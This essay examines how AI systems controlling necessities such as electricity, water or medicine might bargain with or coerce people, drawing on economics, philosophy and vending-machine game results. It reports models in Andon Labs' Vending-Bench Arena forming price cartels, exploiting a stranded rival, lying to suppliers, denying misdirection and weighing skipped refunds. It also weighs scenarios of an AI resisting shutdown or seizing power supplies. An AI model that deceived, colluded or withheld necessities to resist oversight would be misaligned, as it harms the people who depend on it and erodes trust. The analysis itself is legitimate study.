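The best-known evidence of how AI models behave as sellers comes from a business game. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email and sets its own prices. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

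In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played a vending-machine game against three other models. According to the blog Claude World, it persuaded all of them to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing as "Owen", ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 reasoned, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It sold GPT-5.2 goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

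The prices were less extreme than the reasoning. If a chocolate bar cost Opus 4.6 $1, a 75 percent markup would make the price $1.75. GPT-5.2 could sell the bar for the agreed $2.50, and each model would make 75 cents. Many wholesalers charge similar markups to customers who are in no hurry. GPT-5.2 could also order from the ordinary wholesalers, so it depended on Opus 4.6 only until the next delivery.

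A later Anthropic model came closer to planning a holdup. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 identified a chance to profit from a competitor by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", with the aim of dictating his prices. In July, Claude Opus 5 offered its competitors cheap stock if they charged retail prices that it chose, according to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*.

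Dagens reports that Opus 5 broke 11 pricing agreements, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The news reports that presented Opus 5 as the winner were quoting its score from games it had played alone.

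Andon Labs has repeated the test with newer models, and the results changed a great deal in two months. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three new models lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from competitors. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest score in the solo game. The instruction to maximise profit evidently does not force a model to cheat, or make cheating the best way to win.

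A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Opus 4.8 turning down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty might act differently if it controlled something vital and expected no punishment.

These games are weak evidence of how an AI would treat people who needed electricity or insulin. A competitor that runs out of chocolate loses only money. The models also often suspected that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 considered not paying customers' refunds because the customers were simulated "anyway". Each version of the Arena test consisted of only a handful of games, and the repeat tests come from Andon Labs itself. Developers at elizaOS, an open-source project for building AI agents, had to write their own version from the published description because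 the original was not available to run as of May 2026.

### When withholding worked

The table compares the human cases by what the supplier gained and how customers got out of their difficulty.

| Case | What the supplier gained | Time until the pressure eased | What helped customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2000–01 | About $4.1 billion in one summer, shared among sellers | About a year | Price cap, lower use, new plants |
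| Daraprim, 2015 | At least $64.6 million | About four and a half years | An approved generic |
| Gas to Ukraine, 2009 | A higher price for a few months | 20 days | Stored gas, then a new contract |
| Gas to Germany, 2022 | Record profits, then a loss | One winter | Lower use and other suppliers |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Possibly the captain's release | Two months for shipments; years for new mines | New suppliers and redesigned magnets |
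| Rare earths, 2025 | Relief from some tariffs and export restrictions | About two months, then again in October | A truce; substitutes remain scarce |

Suppliers did best when customers had less to lose by meeting their demands than by going without the good. China mostly wanted the United States to withdraw measures introduced only months earlier, and American factories were already short of magnets. In 2022 Russia wanted European governments to abandon a policy they considered vital to their security, and the governments chose to pay more for gas instead.

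The other important difference is how long it took to replace the supplier. Germany could switch to other fuels and suppliers within months, but a new drug manufacturer needed years to enter the market. Small customers who were easy to single out also fared worse than large ones. Daraprim's patients could do little to hurt Vyera, whereas the United States could threaten China with tariffs.

### Which escapes could a more capable controller close?

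Russia made the mistake of reducing the flow in stages from June, which gave Germany a whole summer to fill its gas stores. They were about 99 percent full by early November. A sudden stop in January, with stores running down and no liquefied-gas terminals, would have been far more dangerous. An AI system that could predict the weather, stocks and delivery dates better than its customers could wait to cut supply until their reserves would last the shortest time.

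Suppliers have also learned to block resale to buyers they have cut off. Smugglers weakened China's controls in 2010, so in 2025 China asked applicants for detailed information about who would use the metals. Vyera watched its distributors to prevent resale too. Tracking every shipment takes a lot of clerical work, which AI could do cheaply. Gas and grain would still be hard to trace once mixed with supplies from elsewhere.

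A controller could also keep substitutes from becoming profitable. If an alternative source of electricity would cost a town 70 a month, an operator could keep the town as a customer for decades by charging 69. It could also charge 90, which gives the town a reason to build the alternative, and cut its price only when somebody starts building. Molycorp's bankruptcy shows how badly a fall in price can hurt a new supplier, whether or not anyone caused the fall deliberately. A government can protect the new supplier with a guaranteed price, as the United States has done for MP Materials, but taxpayers bear the cost.

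Better planning would not stop courts and regulators from acting. Shkreli's scheme was elaborate, and he still lost the $64.6 million and his career. A company that used AI to run a similar scheme would face the same courts, and its records might contain better evidence. A state that ran one would have much less to fear from its own courts than a company would.

Customers have often escaped by turning to somebody the supplier did not control. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables and forced its messages onto routes that Britain could monitor. Reddy attributes the eventual decline of Britain's power over cables to wireless radio, alternative routes and other countries' growing awareness of the danger. Likewise, Norwegian and American gas companies made a great deal of money when Russia stopped supplying Germany. To prevent such escapes, a controller would have to own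 the alternatives or persuade their owners to refuse as well. The AI models in the Arena readily proposed such agreements, but broke them when undercutting their partners was more profitable.

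## Would a far stronger AI bargain, and what could humans withhold in return?

Gazprom lost most of its European pipeline sales after it cut off Germany's gas. An AI system that withheld electricity or medicine would also have something to lose, as long as it still needed people. Its bargaining position would depend on how long each side could manage without the other.

### What AI systems need from people

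AI systems need electricity, chips, repairs and legal permission to operate, and people can withhold all of them.

Cutting off electricity works fastest. Data centres usually have enough battery power for a few minutes and enough diesel for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more fuel. An AI that ran a power station could keep its computers going longer, but power stations need spare parts, and many need fuel.

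A refusal to sell new chips would take years to matter, but the owners of chips already in use can switch them off immediately. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI needs computing power for any goal it might have, and that humans currently own all the computers.

Chips also break down. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it cannot physically replace a broken chip.

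The law also gives people leverage over AI systems. A data centre needs planning consent and a grid connection. Courts don't enforce contracts that an AI makes for itself, and its owner can keep whatever it earns. An AI pursuing its own goals would need people to sign contracts and hold property for it, and those people could then demand a bigger share.

Owners of AI systems face holdup too, because they cannot move a data centre if the local utility later raises its prices.

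Even an essential repair crew can lose a dispute. Suppose the operator's plant depends on the town's crew, which stops work to force down the price of power. The plant might run for three months before anything important broke. The town's batteries last only 20 days, even with strict rationing, so the operator can switch off the power and wait. The crew would do better to strike when the plant had already broken down.

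People would also have to act together, because if one repair firm refuses to work for an AI, another can take the job, as with the identical human groups in Mohseni's model. ASML has no comparable rival and could refuse alone, but its managers may have little reason to risk their business for a town on another continent.

This leverage shrinks as AI systems learn to supply themselves. Suppose people need 10 a month to live on while they maintain a plant, and robots could do the same work for 100. The workers can ask for almost 100. If the cost of robots falls to 30, they can ask for no more than 30, and once it falls below 10 they lose the job. Using the leverage may also end it sooner. If workers raise their price to 60, it becomes worth developing a robot that can do the job for 50. Newspapers have protected themselves from printers in much the same way, by owning their presses.

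### Why a selfish AI might not take everything

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what would happen if an AI that didn't care about people wanted something they owned. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc. He first assumes that a government can punish the AI, then removes human advantages one at a time.

Under a working government, the AI can either buy the zinc or steal it. People will punish a theft only if ignoring it would be worse for them than punishing it. If the stolen zinc was worth 40, and shutting down the AI's data centres would cost the economy 50, they won't punish the theft. The AI can work this out in advance, so it steals. A society that relies on the AI's services therefore finds it harder to credibly threaten to switch it off.

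Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their production between territories. An AI that takes everything will drive people away, so it may prefer to take little enough that leaving isn't worthwhile. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year if it takes a moderate amount. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a unit received next year is worth to the AI today. Moderate taking is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, while taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that moderation is at least as good when T is at least (1 − δ)S + δs, or

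δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, taking 30 every year is worth at least as much to the AI as taking everything when its discount factor is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. With a factor of 0.9, taking 30 every year is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. With a factor of 0.5, the totals are 60 and 105, so the AI takes everything.

A single dominant AI faces the same condition even if people have nowhere else to go, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep mining zinc. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in his subjects' output because he can tax it for years. Such an AI might commit to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more.

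That life would not necessarily be pleasant. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, where a patient owner would give its slaves food, education and medical care because healthy people produce more. He argues that an AI would often avoid destroying people, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would treat them well.

Last, Thompson considers an AI that deals with people only once and has no reason to care about their future output. It will empty their warehouses if they are full. But if people produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. The economist Peter Leeson found that producers in precolonial west central Africa used credit this way with bandits. If trade is worth 60 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 50, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at no less than 50/60, or about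 83%, of its value today. Thompson says that people are worse off at each stage than at the last, but in his own payoffs, people who are paid in advance get their best outcome, which is better than being taxed.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people or other systems can back it up. But its discount factor also depends on what it could do with the resources in the meantime. If it could double them in a year by investing them, a unit next year would be worth only half a unit today, a discount factor of 0.5. An AI with a 30 percent chance each year of being replaced by a system with other goals would have a factor of at most 0.7. Both are below 0.74, so the model is much more reassuring about an AI that is secure and growing slowly than about one that is growing fast or expects people to replace it.

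### What changes when the AI is the seller

Thompson's AI takes what people make. An AI that controls electricity or food also has to give something up, because people need supplies before they can produce anything worth taking. If these supplies cost the AI c a year, moderation earns it only T − c, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (S − T + c) / (S − s).

The table shows how the 0.74 changes. In every row, S is 100, and s includes anything the AI can produce for itself after it stops dealing with people.

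| Situation | T | s | c | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's case | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Robots can do some of the mining | 30 | 25 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Robots mine more than the AI could take from people | 30 | 40 | 0 | None is enough |
| AI must supply people | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.95 |
| AI must supply people but can take more | 60 | 5 | 20 | 0.63 |

The cost of supplies includes the value of whatever else the AI could do with them. In the fourth row, if the electricity that keeps the miners alive would be worth 25 or more in the AI's own data centres, the AI would not keep supplying the miners, however patient it was. This is the same problem as the data centre that outbids the town, except that here the AI is both the seller and the rival customer.

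An AI that controls a necessity can also profit more from people, because they will give up far more of what they produce if the alternative is no water. This is why T rises to 60 in the last row. This AI has more reason than Thompson's AI to keep people alive, but it leaves them much poorer.

If an AI controls people's food, they also have a harder time insisting on payment in advance. The people Thompson describes can refuse to produce a surplus because they can still feed themselves. Without their own food production, they could hold out only as long as their stocks lasted. A community that wants to keep this bargaining power needs its own land, seed and water, even if buying food from the AI is cheaper.

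### Would legal rights for AIs make trade better than conflict?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also think a selfish AI might prefer to deal with people, but they argue that the law currently discourages such deals. An owner can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the owner's. A capable AI therefore has reason to resist, people have reason to fear that resistance, and each side does better by attacking first. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

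"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if an AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, 1,667 deals would give an AI more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

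That total treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but if the AI discounts steeply enough, no number of deals will suffice. If it values each deal at a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. With 1,000 deals a year, the AI would have to value gains a year away at 55 percent or more of gains today. With more deals a year, it could discount the future much more steeply and still reach 5,000, so the argument is strongest where people and AIs trade constantly.

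Even then, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people show they intend to cooperate by giving AIs rights early, while doing so is still a sacrifice.

Peace can also come on very unequal terms. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI would instead win 95 percent of the time, its expected share from fighting rises to 76 percent and people's falls to 4 percent. The AI still has good reason to bargain, because war would destroy a fifth of all resources, but it could offer people just 5 percent and they would do better to accept.

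### When people have nothing left to sell

Trade can protect people in the long run only if they have something to offer. Land and minerals would help only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, people would need to sell their work.

Humans might have something to bargain with even if AIs were better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300. The accountant has a *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less to do the job than the lawyer would. Salib and Goldstein think an AI might likewise pay people to look after its servers and save its computing power for something more valuable.

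Whether the AI hires people then depends heavily on which resources it is short of. Suppose a robot uses 2 units of energy and 5 of computing to repair a server, while a person uses no computing but needs 10 units of energy in food, heating and transport. If energy is worth 1 a unit and computing 4, the robot costs 22 and the person only 10, so the AI hires the person. If energy is worth 4 and computing 1, the robot costs 13 and the person 40, so the AI uses the robot. The person is as skilled as before, but the energy needed to keep them alive now costs more than running the robot.

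Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a more capable AI would find new sources of energy, such as fusion, and then be short only of chips, which people can survive without. That could happen, but an AI that uses its new energy to run more chips might soon be short of energy again. They also concede that their proposed rights "will do little good" once people's comparative advantage runs out.

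They also consider forms of leverage that don't depend on anyone wanting to hire people, such as a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. They expect this to hurt AIs much more than people, because most everyday computing uses other hardware, though the difference would be smaller in a society whose hospitals and power stations ran on AI. Installed chips last for years, so the threat would work better against an AI that was still growing than one that already had all the chips it needed.

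Granting AIs property rights also has a drawback, because it would let them buy power stations legally. Salib and Goldstein propose duties to go with the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence. Lawmakers could also limit how much of a region's electricity or water an AI may own.

### Can property protect people who do no work?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that people could be safe even if nobody wanted their labour. They could live off land and shares, which AIs would leave alone because they would want their own property to be secure. He points out that Alaska has about $1 trillion in wealth, and that the other 49 states could easily change the constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder whose property would be next, and would stop working and investing.

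He cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of Russia's factories and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was also under way, so confiscation cannot account for the whole decline, but Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that Alaskans are useful and could fight back. He suggested that AIs could agree to take property only from those who produced nothing, so AIs that were still working would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that they would, because newer AIs would one day make them obsolete too. Weaker AIs would eventually lose their own property under such a rule, so they might refuse to work for the strongest AIs or destroy their own computers before anyone could take them.

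Filan also pointed out that a strong AI could run copies of itself on the computers it took from weaker ones, which makes robbing them more tempting than conquering Alaska. Assadi answered that small, simple AIs might always be the cheapest for some jobs, so the strong ones would only have to build more small ones. His argument depends on many AIs of differing ability existing. He accepts that it fails if a single AI quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, or if a group of AIs coordinates almost perfectly. He puts the chance of AI improving itself explosively through better software at 5 to 10 percent, but says the estimates behind such forecasts are extremely noisy.

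### Owning money is different from being able to buy

Assadi's argument is mainly about theft, but a supplier can refuse to sell to people while respecting their property. In the future he and Filan discuss on AXRP, AIs are happy to sell people what they make. Suppose instead that the other 49 states left Alaskans' land and savings alone but stopped selling them food. Alaska imports most of its food, so Alaskans would soon be in serious trouble despite still owning about $1 trillion of property.

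A refusal to sell would probably frighten other customers less than confiscation would, though it might alarm them if one supplier cut off a whole state. Companies refuse customers all the time, and nobody took Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf as a threat to property in general. Confiscation breaks a rule that everyone recognises, but a supplier that stops selling can say it has run short or found a better customer, so other customers cannot easily tell whether they might be next.

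Ordinary competition gives people better protection against refusal, as long as they have money. But people living off investments still have to match what other buyers would pay. Suppose a family receives $50,000 a year in dividends and spends $8,000 on food and energy. If demand from AI companies raises those prices tenfold, the family needs $80,000 a year for the same food and energy, even though it owns as many shares as before. Shares in a power company would rise in value with electricity prices and might cover the increase. The kind of assets people own therefore matters as much as their value, and a share in the local power station protects them better than savings of the same value.

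Assadi also describes how the strong can get what they want without outright confiscation. President Thomas Jefferson hoped that Native Americans would take up farming that needed less land and trade the rest for ploughs and training. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and thinks it made economic sense for the United States, though he does not claim it was just. An AI that controlled a region's water could make a similar offer for the region's farmland.

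### Could institutions stop serving people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that existing laws and markets would keep protecting people. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and the changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and a government that taxes those companies depends less on taxing its citizens. This could happen without any AI stealing anything or planning to take over. In the worst case, people struggle to afford basic needs in a very rich economy.

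This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because people own land and shares only as long as a government recognises their ownership. An electricity regulator that answers mainly to AI companies could let them outbid households without any change to property law.

One reply, suggested by Salib and Goldstein's account, is that foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote still keep their property in most countries, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of having them there. But these groups bring in money or work, so their example is little evidence of how people who can offer neither would be treated. Assadi claims that AIs would protect property for their own sake, which would cover such people, but he also expects AIs to end up owning most of the world's property.

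People may also have more control over the change than Kulveit and his co-authors fear. They can vote while governments still need them, and they can use AI advisers to find out when a law works against them. Assadi suggests people might be upgraded to stay useful, although he does not rely on this. Governments that live off oil already don't need their citizens' taxes. Some treat their people badly, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has saved much of the money for its citizens. Norway's experience suggests that people would do best to secure their claims on AI's wealth, and on the necessities it controls, before their work loses its value.

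### Greed, pressure and indifference

A controller may withhold an essential resource because it wants to make money, change what people do, or use the resource for something else. How people can respond depends on the reason.

A greedy controller will resume supply for a high enough price, and people with reserves or another supplier can hold out for a lower one. Thompson's AI is greedy in this sense, so people's ability to stop producing gives them some power over it.

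Strategic pressure is harder to end with money, because the controller gives up income now to prevent something it fears or to gain power later. Russia did this in 2022 when it wanted European governments to abandon Ukraine. An AI might warn a town that any attempt to replace it would interrupt the water supply. Offering a higher price would not help if the AI expected the town to switch it off a month later. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might work best here, because an AI with enforceable rights would have less to fear from people and so less reason to threaten them. A government could also offer something narrower, such as a guarantee to preserve a retired system's weights.

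An indifferent controller makes no demands that people could meet. It uses the electricity for its own computers, and the town loses power. Thompson suggests that people could still offer an indifferent AI something to stop harming them. This could work if the AI wanted anything they had, but he describes a self-sufficient AI with no interest in human resources, so it is hard to see what they could offer.

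The same motives apply to a company or state that uses AI. A company that cuts off a poor district to supply a data centre may not dislike anyone who lives there. But its owners live among other people, who can vote against, sue or shame them. This gives the district some leverage even when it has no money.

An offer of more money can help people tell these motives apart. A greedy controller will name a price, while one applying pressure will ask for something else. If the controller rejects every offer and makes none of its own, people should stop negotiating and use their remaining reserves to restore supply.

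## When are terms for a necessity coercive although no one uses force?

A town whose reserves have run out may have to accept whatever terms the operator controlling its electricity sets. The council can read the contract before signing, and nobody threatens to hurt anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether the operator has coerced the town or only driven a hard bargain, largely because they disagree about what the operator already owed the town.

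Four cases bring out the differences. The AI in each may be a company's tool or a system with its own goals.

- An AI invents a cure for a disease that kills within a year. A course of treatment costs $1,000 to make, and the AI charges $200,000.
- An AI secretly buys all the stocks of an old drug and the factories that make it, then raises the price from $1,000 to $50,000.
- The operator sells the town cheap electricity until it has scrapped its generators, then raises the monthly price from 40 to 90 (in thousands of dollars, as before).
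- The operator keeps the price at 40, but will supply the town only if it can choose the members of the council.

### The only spring in the desert

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek describes coercion as making people serve someone else's purposes by arranging their options so that obeying is the least painful. The coercer must threaten harm in order to bring about certain conduct, so someone who borrows the library book you wanted changes your plans but does not coerce you.

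In Hayek's view, most monopolists cannot coerce anyone. A famous painter who demands a very high fee is not coercing the customer, who can live without a portrait. But suppose people settle at an oasis, expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then every spring but one dries up. They now have to do whatever its owner demands or die, and Hayek calls this "a clear case of coercion". He thinks a man who takes a miserable job to save his family from starving is not coerced, as long as nobody caused his situation in order to make him do something. Hayek thinks such a situation affects the man's freedom in the same way a fire or a flood would.

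In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a review first published in 1961, Hamowy (1981) asked whether a reasonable price would be one dollar a gallon, ten, or a thousand when there is no competition to set one. He also imagined an owner who thinks the spring is sacred and refuses to sell at any price. The settlers would die of thirst, but Hayek's definition of coercion does not cover this owner because he isn't trying to make them do anything.

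In his reply, *Freedom and Coercion* (1981), Hayek added that coercion must leave people worse off than if the coercer had not acted. Selling them something new leaves them better off, however high the price. He made an exception for the oasis, for the only doctor available to perform an urgent operation, and for similar rescues. He thought the potential rescuer should have a legal duty to help, even if the person in danger cannot pay. People count on such help as a right, so refusing it except on unusual terms harms them.

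This gives the settlers a claim against the owner of the sacred spring, but does not settle what the water should cost. It also fits badly with Hayek's book, where he argued against defining coercion as a violation of rights because societies create rights partly to prevent coercion. In his reply, whether the owner coerces people depends on what they have a right to count on.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard rejected the exception. In a critique reprinted by Mises Daily, he argues that the spring's owner, like the painter, merely declines an exchange. On this view, Rothbard doesn't have to work out a reasonable price, but he would have to say that settlers who promised lifelong obedience for water did so freely.

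Hayek suggested requiring a monopolist in this position to charge every customer the same price. The owner could then no longer single out a settler he disliked or demand personal favours. But the rule can leave poor customers without water. Suppose eight families can pay at most $10 a week for water and two can pay $100. If the water costs the owner nothing, he earns $100 by charging everyone $10 and $200 by charging everyone $100, so he charges $100 and the eight poorer families get none. If he could charge each family a different price, he would supply all ten. The rule would matter more if an AI were selling the water, because it might estimate very accurately how much each family could pay.

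### Water holes and new drugs

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argues that owners may usually charge what they like or refuse to sell, but people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if they had remained free to use it. He calls this limit the *Lockean proviso*, after the 17th-century philosopher John Locke.

Under Nozick's proviso, a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he wants. Nor may he charge whatever he wants if his water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even though he did nothing wrong. The proviso also forbids anyone to buy up all the drinkable water. Nozick thinks this would rarely happen in a market, because the price would rise as the buyer acquired more. But he imagines someone making secret bids to all the owners at once, each of whom sells expecting to be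 able to buy more water from the others.

Nozick would, however, let a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even if patients will die without it. The patients are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, and other people can still get the chemicals. For the same reason, Nozick would let somebody else buy the researcher's entire supply.

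Some details of Nozick's water hole case matter more when the owner is an AI. He says in a footnote that the case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. An AI that predicted a drought and dug deeper wells than anyone else might therefore be free to charge what it liked, even though its customers would need the water just as much.

Nozick also proposes that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the same invention. If human researchers would have found the AI's cure eight years later, the AI could keep its monopoly for eight years. But nobody could estimate that time well if human researchers had given up because AIs were so much better at the work.

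G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick sets the baseline too low. Suppose a man gathers food worth 10 a day from land that nobody owns. A newcomer takes the land, organises the work so that it produces 50, and pays the man 11. By Nozick's standard the man has no complaint, because he used to get 10. But if he had taken the land himself, or the two had owned it together, he might have had 25 or more.

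A defender of Nozick could answer that somebody would always have done better under some other arrangement, so a stricter test might rule out all private property. That is a good reason not to compare a person's position with every alternative, but it does not explain why the right comparison is with land that nobody owns. Nozick says his baseline is so low that the proviso matters only in catastrophes and on desert islands. A town that kept 1 percent of the value of its electricity could still be far above that baseline.

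### Threats, offers and what people are owed

In a 1969 essay, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes someone worse off than normal if they refuse, and an offer does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes his example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what should happen, since nobody should beat the slave at all.

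The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made the moral standard central in *Coercion* (1987). On his account, a proposal is coercive if people have no reasonable choice but to give in and refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate their rights. A customer who must pay the electricity bill or lose power may be desperate, but the company does no wrong by expecting payment. A threatened beating might leave you no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not excuse murder.

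New York's highest court used similar reasoning in 1971, in *Austin Instrument v. Loral*. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy with parts from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded more money, including for parts it had already agreed to sell at a lower price. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it paid. The court let Loral recover the extra money because Austin had threatened to break its contract and Loral could not get the parts elsewhere in time.

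The town's case is harder if the operator breaks no contract. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", roughly how things would stand without the person making the proposal. For the town, the answer depends on when we subtract the operator. A price of 90 is an offer compared with losing the operator today, but it leaves the town worse off than if it had never met the operator, because the town would then still have its generators.

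Whether the operator blocked the alternatives also matters. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on, while stopping anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the job offer coercive, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in stopping the boats. An operator that buys every spare generator in the region, or persuades the state to ban them, acts much like that employer, but one that only sells cheaper power does not.

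Critics often object that Wertheimer's test requires us to know what the operator owes the town before we can say whether the operator coerces anyone. People who disagree about property rights will then disagree about coercion for the same reasons, so calling the terms coercive will not help settle their dispute. The test also has trouble with justified coercion, such as the state's threat to imprison burglars, which most people would call coercive although it does not violate burglars' rights.

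Wertheimer's partial answer, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, is that different questions call for different baselines. A judge deciding whether a contract binds the town can ask what the law and earlier agreements required of the operator. This works well where there are settled rules, but there are hardly any about what an AI system with its own property would owe people who depended on it.

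### Choosing because there is nothing else

Nozick also argued that a worker who must take a job or starve chooses it voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. Serena Olsaretti disputes this in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She thinks a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone is to blame.

She describes Daisy, who lives in a desert city. Nobody stops Daisy from leaving, but she would die crossing the desert, so she stays, though not voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence and couldn't leave if she tried. She has less freedom than Daisy, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there.

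Two towns could therefore pay the same operator the same price, one voluntarily and the other not. A town with good generators might pay 60 because grid power is less trouble. A town without generators pays because its hospital would otherwise close, and it would pay even if the operator were a charity.

This view needs a standard for which alternatives are acceptable. Hamowy had raised a similar problem with Hayek's remark that a monopolist might coerce people by controlling what they most value. Hamowy imagined a guest who cares so much about social standing that he agrees to wash all the dishes to be invited to a party. Olsaretti avoids calling that choice involuntary by using an objective standard, under which missing a party is an acceptable alternative however much the guest minds. Dying of thirst is not acceptable under that standard.

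A patient with a burst appendix agrees to an operation because the alternative is death. On Olsaretti's definition the choice is not voluntary, yet the surgeon has done nothing wrong and should operate. The best defence of her definition is that an involuntary choice can still be good and have fair consequences, but it can't be what makes the terms fair. If the surgeon charges $5 million, she has to justify the price by something other than the patient's agreement.

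### Power that nobody has used

Suppose the operator never raises the price above 40 and has no plans to. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can lack freedom even then. He uses *domination* to mean that someone can interfere in another person's choices at will, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, and knows that the master's mood may change. Likewise, if the operator were a council's only supplier and could turn off its power tomorrow, the council would consider how the operator might react before it voted on anything.

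Pettit has to explain why refusing to sell counts as interference. His example is a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine, or who sells it only at an extortionate price. The pharmacist makes the customer's position worse than usual practice would lead anyone to expect. So Pettit also relies on a baseline, but he takes it from ordinary practice rather than from property rights.

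The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer doubts that unused power reduces other people's freedom much. He imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community, who could rule them but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer argues that if there is almost no chance of the giant coming down, his neighbours are hardly less free because of him.

Pettit answers that the neighbours would still be living by the giant's permission. Kramer seems right that a remote danger matters less than a likely one, but his argument depends on a reliable estimate of how likely the danger is. People have little basis for estimating this with AI. In Andon Labs' vending-machine games, for example, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels and its successor refused to. A town that trusts its present AI supplier might find that it behaves differently after the next software update.

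Pettit accepts remedies other than taking away the operator's plant. Competition helps because a customer who can leave is no longer at the supplier's mercy, and a regulator that can overrule the supplier helps too. On this view, the town should want those protections while relations are still good.

### Locke on using another person's need

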